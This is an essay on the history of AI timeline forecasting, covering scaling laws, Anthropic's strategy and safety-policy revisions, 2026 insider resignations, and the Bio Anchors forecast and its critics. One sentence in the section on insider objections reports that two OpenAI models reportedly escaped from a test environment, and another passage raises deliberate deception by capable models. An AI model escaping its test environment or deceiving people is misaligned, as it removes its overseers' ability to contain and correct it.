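The scaling hypothesis is the belief that more compute, more data and larger models will by themselves keep making AI more generally capable. Dario Amodei, one of the three advisers behind Karnofsky's 10% estimate, came to believe it gradually. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), that this began in his first AI job, at an American laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu. His task was to build the best speech recognition system he could. He had plenty of data and processors, so he tried obvious things such as adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it more recordings. The results followed very regular patterns, but he was new to the field and didn't realise that noticing this was unusual.

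Amodei at first assumed the pattern was limited to speech, but by 2017 he had also seen it in video games and robotics. He thought robots only lacked data, though many people considered robotics a counterexample.

In 2017, while at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he recalled in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the memo argued that clever new techniques matter very little and that only about seven things matter much. The first five were the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and variety of the data, the length of training, and a goal that a model can keep improving at indefinitely, such as predicting the next word of a text or winning a game. The last two were technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

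If Amodei was right, AGI might be much closer than people thought. In 2016, Karnofsky had guessed that transformative AI might take one to three more breakthroughs as broad as deep learning, and the timing of breakthroughs can't be planned. On Amodei's hypothesis, developers might need almost no new breakthroughs and could make most of the remaining progress by spending more.

Language models convinced Amodei that the scaling hypothesis applied generally. Completing a sentence that begins "two plus two equals" requires some arithmetic, and continuing a story in which Chuck removes an object while Mary isn't looking requires keeping track of what Mary believes. GPT-1, OpenAI's first such model, was trained on a narrow collection of fiction but could do various other tasks after a little extra training. GPT-2 was trained on a much wider sample of text from the web. When Amodei gave a model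 a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect performing a crude statistical regression, though it had never been trained on that exact task.

Amodei recalls that in 2019 he gave the scaling hypothesis about a 50% chance of being right. He said this after the hypothesis had made his reputation, so he may remember his judgment as better than it was, but he also admits mistakes. In 2020 he thought that GPT-3 had captured most of the essence of language and that reinforcement learning might be a better use of compute than larger models, but the larger models kept improving.

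### A law for language models

Kaplan and colleagues quantified the hypothesis. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

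If a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more data, the loss *L* depends on compute *C* as follows:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%, so a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 21% in total. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. At a loss of 3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5% (a geometric mean), and an 11% cut in the loss raises this to about 7%.

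The relation held while compute grew a hundred-million-fold. Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. This supported Amodei's view that size matters more than ingenuity, though mainly for transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the laws held.

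*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For each tenfold increase in compute, the model should grow about fivefold and the data only twofold. (DeepMind researchers later concluded that the two should grow equally fast.) *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, credits this advice with leading to models as large as GPT-3, which was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that most people, Gwern included, were surprised that such an increase didn't run into diminishing returns.

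Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, and by that measure returns had always been diminishing, since each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute as the last. Gwern, however, was writing about what the model could do, and a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability.

### Why a smooth curve gives no date

The scaling law relates loss to compute, so to forecast a date for AGI, one must also estimate how fast compute will grow and guess how low the loss must be. The table uses invented loss targets to show how much these two assumptions affect the date.

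| If AGI needed a loss lower by | Compute would have to grow | Years, if compute grows tenfold a year | Years, if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87 times | 2 | 6 |
| 30% | 1,250 times | 3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 million times | 6 | 20 |

The scaling law supplies only the second column. Compute for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, but no company can increase its spending at that rate for long. Nobody knew which row was right, or whether any level of loss would be enough.

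One difficulty is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is hard to predict particular abilities from it. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to the steady growth of an economy, which doesn't show which inventions are responsible. Amodei compared it to the weather, where a forecaster can predict an average much better than a particular day. Some abilities, such as arithmetic, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. But before a model answered a sum correctly, the probability it assigned to the right answer had already been climbing, from one in a million to one in a thousand. A researcher could therefore anticipate the ability, but only by knowing in advance what to measure.

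The law also had to fail eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that their equations contradicted each other at about a trillion parameters, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They conjectured that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in written language. Their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it did not indicate whether such a model would be an AGI.

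The scaling laws shortened people's timelines indirectly, by weakening a reason to expect a long wait. When Amodei's group first measured the trends, a model cost between $1,000 and $10,000 to train, and they forecast that the trends would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. A forecaster who accepted this could no longer assume that progress would stall until someone had a new idea. But forecasting a date still required judgement. By February 2026 Amodei gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and his reasons included both the scaling trends and the abilities of recent models.

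### The break with OpenAI

Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with other researchers who had built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Anthropic's founders included Kaplan, Chris Olah and Amodei's sister Daniela. In the Fortune interview *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said the group had held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, and that scaling alone wasn't enough, because adding compute doesn't specify a model's values. A model trained to predict text learns to continue both kind and cruel letters, but this training doesn't specify which kind it should write.

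OpenAI's leaders also believed in scaling, so that belief alone can't explain the departure. Amodei acknowledged this in 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the group left because it felt, for reasons he preferred not to go into, that the leaders weren't serious about building the technology carefully.

The journalist Karen Hao has reported a more personal conflict, in which OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a commercial product sooner than Amodei wanted and he felt that Sam Altman had misled him. An early Anthropic employee has called Hao an unreliable source on the company. Amodei runs a competitor to OpenAI and has an interest in presenting the split as a matter of principle. In both accounts, the group had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders.

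The founders' timelines probably explain why they started a company better than why they left OpenAI. People who distrust their managers may resign no matter when they expect AGI. If these researchers had expected it in 2070, they could have gone to universities and studied small models. Instead, they started a company that would need enormous sums of money, because they thought the models of the next few years would matter a great deal.

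### The case for building what they feared

Anthropic explained its strategy in March 2023. The argument in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may have effects as large as those of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade.
2. Nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to behave well.
3. Safety research progresses fastest through experiments, and many of the most important experiments need the largest models.
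4. An organisation that puts safety first should therefore build such models.

Anthropic expected rapid AI progress mostly because of how much models had improved with scale. In 2019 its founders had thought that logical reasoning, long-term memory or working with images as well as text might be barriers to further progress, but some of these had since been overcome. Training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble telescope had, so developers could afford to continue scaling. Anthropic thought this view was more likely right than wrong, but admitted that its own work might bias its judgment.

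The second step would be a concern on any timeline. People may have trouble judging an AI more capable than they are, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

The third step depends partly on timelines. Amodei's main example was debate, a method he had worked on at OpenAI in 2018. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Researchers could propose the method without a large model, but they needed one to test it, because the models of the time couldn't argue coherently enough for anyone to judge. Some dangers, such as deliberate deception, might also appear only in very capable systems.

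A safety group could still wait for training to get cheaper. In 2023 Amodei accepted that a leading model cost very roughly $100 million to train, and in 2025 he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year. On those figures, a laboratory that waited two years could train a similar model for about $6 million. The delay would use up a fifth of the remaining time if AGI was ten years away, but only a twentieth if it was forty years away. Short timelines therefore make it much more important to study the newest models now.

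The fourth step depends most on short timelines. It assumes that today's leading companies will still matter when AGI arrives, and that governments and universities won't have had time to build an alternative. It also assumes that rivals would go ahead without Anthropic and that Anthropic can influence them. Amodei called this hoped-for influence a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good safety practice and others have a reason to match it.

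Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. If existing methods were nearly enough, the company would help apply them. If the problem proved impossible to solve, it would gather the evidence and warn others so that they could help prevent advanced AI from being developed. When Patel asked how a small company could keep up once training runs cost $10 billion, Amodei saw three possibilities: Anthropic could fall behind, accept the compromises needed to stay in front, or support a government-enforced slowdown, which was the outcome he hoped for.

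### Did the founders speed up the race?

The most serious criticism is that Anthropic's founders and funders helped create the race they gave as their reason for taking part. While Amodei's group was at OpenAI, the company's language models grew about a thousandfold in parameters within three years. The group then published the scaling laws and a long description of GPT-3, which showed competitors what to try, and later founded another competitor. Critics add that early investments from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz helped Anthropic recruit people concerned about AI risk, because both men were known for taking it seriously.

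The usual reply, that someone else would have scaled language models anyway, is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own account. He says his group was among the first to believe in scaling and that the idea seemed very unlikely to others at the time. Google had invented the transformer, but its executives didn't invest heavily in large language models until after ChatGPT. If few people believed in scaling, those who acted on it probably affected when it happened. The reply is more convincing when applied to Anthropic than to GPT-3, because by 2021 OpenAI already had the method and a wealthy partner in Microsoft.

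Paul Christiano and Altman have both offered a different defence of scaling, based on unused hardware. If nobody trains large models while chips keep getting cheaper, the first company to try may jump several generations at once and leave the world no time to react. Gradual scaling avoids this jump. But large models increase the demand for chips, so manufacturers build more factories, and Altman has tried to raise huge sums for new ones. The defence works only if early scaling uses up more spare capacity than it causes people to build.

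Some people who are worried about AI think it matters more who does the research than how soon it happens. If everyone who cared about the danger avoided the leading companies, progress might slow a little, but the people left building AGI would care less about safety. The strength of this argument depends on timelines and on how hard alignment is. A year's delay matters a lot to someone who thinks alignment researchers are a few years from a solution, but little to someone who thinks the developers' care in the final months will decide the outcome.

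Tallinn has responded to the complaint about funders by saying that Anthropic could have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but that its founders didn't want investors who cared mainly about profit to shape the early strategy. He grants that his involvement may have helped with recruitment, and says he puts the proceeds of his AI investments into AI safety. If he is right about the venture capitalists, his money didn't speed Anthropic up. But this would be true of many investments in a popular company, and it doesn't address the concern about endorsement.

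### The first Claude and a disputed promise

Anthropic's best evidence of restraint is its decision to keep the first version of Claude, its chatbot, for safety research after training it in spring 2022. Amodei says the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became famous.

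Anthropic gave up a great commercial opportunity by delaying Claude's release, so the founders' concern was probably sincere. The delay did little to slow the race, which OpenAI started instead. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to release Claude, explaining that it was no longer so far ahead of the models the public could already use.

Many supporters concluded that Anthropic had promised never to release models more capable than those already available. Moskovitz believed that it had such a policy. The disagreement sharpened as Anthropic began to compete for the lead. Some employees replied that holding back had been a practical priority for a time but never a commitment.

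The wording of the 2023 statement supports the employees. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. It didn't promise to stay behind its competitors. Its leaders may have promised more in private to investors and recruits, but outsiders can't check this. Even so, people who gave money or took jobs because they expected restraint had reason to feel misled if nobody at the company corrected them.

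### From a promise to pause to a plan

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stricter safeguards whenever a model reached certain dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Because the policy depended on abilities rather than dates, it would in principle work whether AGI was three years away or thirty.

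The early revisions were modest. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the October 2024 version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The company also disclosed small breaches, including a set of tests finished three days late. In May 2025, the month it first applied the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

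Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

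The company also said that federal politics had turned against regulation, and that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. One security standard, designed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, was unachievable at the time.

Fast progress had therefore weakened the policy, even though it contained no dates. Anthropic had counted on scientists to measure each danger and on governments to respond to it before the next generation of models arrived, but neither kept up.

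The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, which outsiders review in some circumstances. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this is a much weaker assurance than an obligation, since any company is free to pause.

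The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. In its defence, Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, also credits such policies with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The race to the top had produced some results, mostly rules about testing and disclosure, but even Anthropic's own policy no longer included the promise to pause.

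### Insiders object, 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The letter came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years of researching how to train models there and at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by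 the end of the decade. A short timeline had been part of the founders' case for building large models, and Coxon now treated it as a reason to stop. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested and so had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of the company's products.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan to align a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. In 2023 it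 had said that if alignment looked unsolvable, its role would be to sound the alarm. Hubinger and Marks were doing something close to that, though Marks stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

Yoshua Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that AI companies admitted the danger but said they were locked in a race. Two weeks later, in the letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he rejected the argument that each company has to build powerful AI first because only it will behave well. He thought no company or country was ready to build it safely. Bengio had once considered the risks remote himself, until ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much further along than he had assumed.

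Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, which is the best reason for a safety researcher to stay. He also had an interest in whether they stayed, because he was recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. One resignation may have little effect if the company quickly hires a less worried replacement, but many resignations at once would be harder to deal with. Amodei and Altman had both addressed the Security Council, and Bengio said their speeches were very similar to his. He replied that their actions weren't those of leaders who truly believed they had a choice.

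## The biological anchors forecast and why it put the date too late

The scaling laws of 2020 gave no date for AGI, because they didn't show how much compute it would need or when anyone could pay for it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate both in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), which she posted that September. It became known as Bio Anchors, short for biological anchors, because it compared AI training with the computation that brains and evolution perform. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, although most of Cotra's assumptions had held up well.

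Cotra warned that her numbers were still changing and weren't Open Philanthropy's official view, and she asked readers not to share the main graphs on their own, but the forecast spread anyway. Karnofsky had offered no median in 2016, but in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) he called Bio Anchors the most informative forecast he knew and said his own best guesses were similar. The forecast had therefore reached the people who decided on Open Philanthropy's grants.

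### How the model works

Cotra asked in what year a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model whose many copies would together count as transformative AI. Such AI might well arrive some other way, for example through many smaller systems working together. But one enormous training run is a brute-force method whose cost someone can at least try to estimate. The model has four steps:

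1. Estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, using several comparisons with biology.
2. Weight the comparisons by how plausible they are and combine them into one probability distribution.
3. Project how much compute the biggest spender could buy in each later year, and how much more better algorithms would get out of it.
4. Find the probability, for each year, that the affordable compute exceeds the requirement.

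The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 of them. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a summary by a group that studies trends in AI, gives these medians for the six comparisons, or anchors:

| Anchor | What training is compared to | FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
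| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting from a second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15–20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15–20% |
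| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the last 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor was too low. The three horizon anchors together had 65%, though summaries disagree about whether the short or the long one had 20%.

The horizon anchors start from the brain, which has about 10^15 synapses. If each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is worth about one FLOP, the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, though this could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Cotra assumed that an artificial network would need about ten times as much, because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. Based on the networks of 2020, a network using that much compute would have about 10^15 parameters, and Cotra used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would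 need. Training it would take roughly 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the "horizon length" in seconds.

The horizon length is how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that is learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the forecast, since the plausible values ranged from one second to a billion seconds. A long task doesn't always need a long horizon. As Karnofsky pointed out, a model that has learned to add one good sentence to a half-finished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step.

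For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures with neurons were alive at any given time and that each computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Karnofsky considered this anchor very conservative, because machine learning can make progress much faster than natural selection.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. Cotra projected three trends that would make such runs affordable. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the first two trends to level off eventually.

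A rough calculation for 2050 starts with the price of compute, which halves twelve times in thirty years, so a dollar buys about 4,000 times as much compute as in 2020. If algorithms improve at the same rate, each FLOP also does 4,000 times as much. With 3% annual growth, 1% of the US economy would be about $500 billion, enough to buy about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That would do as much as nearly 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is well above what the medium-horizon anchor requires but below what the long-horizon and evolution anchors require, so the probability comes out near one half.

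The full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise. Her best guess from the model was an 18% chance by 2036, the end of the 20-year window that Karnofsky had chosen in 2016. But her conservative settings gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%, as *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out.

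### Cotra moves her median to 2040

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Cotra's overall estimate of the chance by 2036 had been about 15% when she wrote the original report.

The most important reason was that she now thought a less capable AI would be enough. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a scientist does, but automating most of the work of AI research now seemed to her to have almost the same effect, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining abilities. If people would need ten years to get from that point to an AI scientist, and AI researchers made the field ten times faster, the same progress would take one year.

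This also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had put much of her weight on long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and training for that might require many long attempts. An AI that writes and tests machine learning code might not need that ability at first, so she gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, with a horizon of about one second. Her old short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 seconds.

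Another of her reasons was that she had treated spending and research progress as fixed trends, but profitable AI products would attract more investment, and AI might do some of the research itself. Her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 had also been too low by nearly a factor of ten. Meanwhile, deep learning had kept improving with scale and had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks.

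Some evidence favoured a later date. New scaling results from DeepMind implied that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had assumed. She was also surprised that companies had done so little to commercialise language models. She wrote this in August 2022, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Cotra said most of the change came from thinking and talking about the question rather than from events. Her reasons did not include any new measurement of how fast algorithms were improving, though a reader asked about evidence that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year.

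### Davidson's model of AI research speeding itself up

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built the feedback from investment and automation into a new model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023). He kept Cotra's distribution for how much compute AGI would need but replaced her fixed trends with an economic simulation. In the simulation, as AI does more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms and makes the economy grow faster, which pays for larger training runs. Those runs produce AI that can do still more tasks.

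Davidson defined AGI as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median date for it was 2043, which he compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. The ten-year difference came from the feedback, a higher limit on spending, and the possibility of automating work earlier by running AI systems on huge amounts of compute.

Davidson mainly wanted to know how fast the last stage would go. He estimated that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, measured by economic value. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. His median estimate of the time between AI that could readily automate a fifth of these tasks and AI that could automate all of them was only about three years.

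### What went wrong

The largest error in Bio Anchors was in how fast effective compute would grow. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander used this work to explain where Bio Anchors went wrong. By the figures in Alexander's review, physical compute for the largest models was growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms were becoming 3.0 times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year.

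Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth in total. This is probably a slip, since he gives the same figure for the measured growth in physical compute alone. Crox puts the original assumption at about 2.5-fold. Cotra's long-run trends also multiply to about 2.5, with spending growing 1.4-fold and compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each growing 1.3-fold.

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version of the model. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

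| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Arrival, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Crox's figure for the original assumption) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for it) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 12 | 2032 |

The first row gives Cotra's date almost exactly. The match is partly luck, because she expected spending to rise faster than its long-run trend before 2025 and eventually to hit a ceiling, but it supports the lower figure for what she assumed.

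The estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for somewhat more than half of the error. If Cotra had used the measured rate and changed nothing else, growth would have been about 5.8-fold a year and the simplified date would have been 2036. Most of the remaining error was in physical compute. Alexander thinks Cotra came impressively close on spending and prices, but she did not account for companies' training runs getting longer each year. Her smaller errors also happened to make the date later.

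Cotra had taken her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, which is a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't directly improve the training of a model that doesn't exist yet. She said that readers might instead want to adjust the figure toward faster progress, and that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

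Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. AlexNet was impressive by 2012 standards, but matching it soon became easy and there was little left to improve. There was much more to improve at the frontier. Using the AlexNet figure without adjustment wouldn't have corrected the forecast, since it implies algorithmic progress of only about 1.7-fold a year.

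The simplified calculation treats the twelve orders of magnitude as known, although Cotra's anchors alone covered thirteen. The choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast, because each extra order of magnitude delays the date by two and a half years at 2.5-fold growth but by only one year at 10.7-fold growth. The calculation also assumes that growth never slows. Crox expected it to slow before long, because by about 2030 the next generation of models would need budgets approaching $1 trillion. The calculation also ignores any help that AI gives to AI research, which could bring the date forward, and it assumes that enough compute guarantees success.

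### Whether correcting the growth rate is enough

Alexander defends Bio Anchors mainly by arguing that someone who had guessed one or two inputs correctly in 2020 would have produced a remarkably good forecast. With Epoch's numbers, he writes, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, close to what many people in the field expected in early 2026.

Crox's calculation supports this less strongly than Alexander suggests. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also had to reduce the compute that AGI would need from 10^36 FLOP, which came from the biological comparisons, to about 10^32.

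Crox based the lower requirement on the AI systems of late 2024. He guessed that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that training them with 2020 algorithms would have taken 10^27 FLOP. Davidson had thought that going from 1% of tasks to all of them would take about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from 2.5% requires a somewhat smaller increase, which puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This estimate is also shaky, since Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence, but it is based on what AI can do rather than on the brain.

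With both corrections, the model gave a date of late 2028. Crox's scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. So Bio Anchors needed a better growth rate, and probably a different starting point, to get near current forecasts.

### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky had argued in December 2021 that no choice of inputs could make the method reliable. He wrote his criticism as a dialogue, partly with younger versions of himself. It began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, when he thought computers would match the brain's processing power. Moravec was nearly right about the computers, but human-level AI didn't follow. A defender of Bio Anchors could answer that Moravec had overlooked training, which takes much more computation than running the finished system. Yudkowsky thought this showed that people who don't know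 how to build a mind can't tell which requirements they have overlooked.

He saw no reason why an engineered mind should use about as much computation as an evolved one, since aeroplanes don't fly by flapping their wings. He also expected new methods to appear before 2050 and make the calculation irrelevant. He thought Cotra's gradual improvement in algorithms couldn't represent a change that made the impossible possible.

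Yudkowsky argued that this made the date earlier and not only more uncertain, even though the next method could also take a long time to find or need more compute. He reasoned that either deep learning would reach AGI before 2050, or the many people looking for something better would probably find it first. He declined to give a probability distribution of his own, which makes his forecast harder to score.

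He added that forecasters tend to predict AI about thirty years from whenever they are writing, and that Cotra's median was 32 years away. Muehlhauser had noticed a similar pattern in 2016. This coincidence is a reason to be suspicious of the forecast, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the calculation.

Karnofsky replied that the report didn't assume what Yudkowsky said it did about how people would build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found but still considered the method useful for setting limits. He argued that if even a crude method would become affordable this century, transformative AI would probably arrive by then. This defence works well for the late end of the range but less well for the early end because, as Alexander notes, the model gave less than a 10%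 chance of a date as early as the median in current discussion.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected more narrowly that a few guesses determined the result of a very long report. The main argument was about Moore's law. If computers keep getting cheaper indefinitely, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of compute, even enough to simulate evolution, so most of the report's detail adds little. Alexander was never convinced, because a forecast of when compute reaches a given level is useful even if it depends on that assumption. But Nostalgebraist also complained, almost in passing, that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things", such as by relying on a single source for algorithmic progress. Alexander now thinks this was the most important point.

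Some people accepted the framework but still found the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he gave 2025–2040 as the most likely period for transformative AI. He also noticed that Cotra had entered the rates for prices and algorithms as single numbers. A probability distribution for each rate would have given more weight to very early dates and might have shown how much the forecast depended on these rates.

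Without that analysis, the model could look more robust than it was. One reader changed the anchor weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, and assumed that prices would fall more slowly and algorithms would improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065 because these changes partly cancelled out.

A date around 2050 may also have survived because it sounded reasonable. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that the arguments made him think Bio Anchors was more likely to be too late than too early, but that he preferred to err on the conservative side. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she might be revising too slowly because a large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. She also recognised a pressure in the other direction, since most of her friends believed in short timelines. A simpler explanation for the largest error is that hardly anyone had measured algorithmic progress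 in deep learning by 2020.

### The dispute in 2026

Alexander thinks Cotra has been closer to right about how AI would progress, and Yudkowsky about the timing. Larger training runs and steadily better algorithms produced most of the gains, and no new method has replaced deep learning. But Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would come before 2050 whether or not a new method appeared, and Alexander thinks this was basically right.

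*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that this is too generous to Cotra. Since 2024, companies have improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which takes extra compute when a model runs, on top of the compute used to train it. The essay estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had grown about a hundredfold. It treats this shift as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander considers it too small to count, and one reader of the essay added that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

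They disagree partly about what counts as a new method. If longer reasoning is equivalent to a certain amount of extra compute, Cotra's framework can include it as algorithmic progress, and her only mistake was to expect too little of it. If it changes how ability grows with compute, her projection left out something that assuming faster algorithmic progress wouldn't have fixed.

The essay is more persuasive about the anchors. Multiplying several guesses can give a good rough estimate, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. With five guesses, each off by about a factor of two, the product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But this depends on every guess having some connection to the thing it measures. The essay expresses doubt that the computation done by ancient worms has any bearing on AI, and argues that people should have distrusted the method's other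 numbers once it produced that one.

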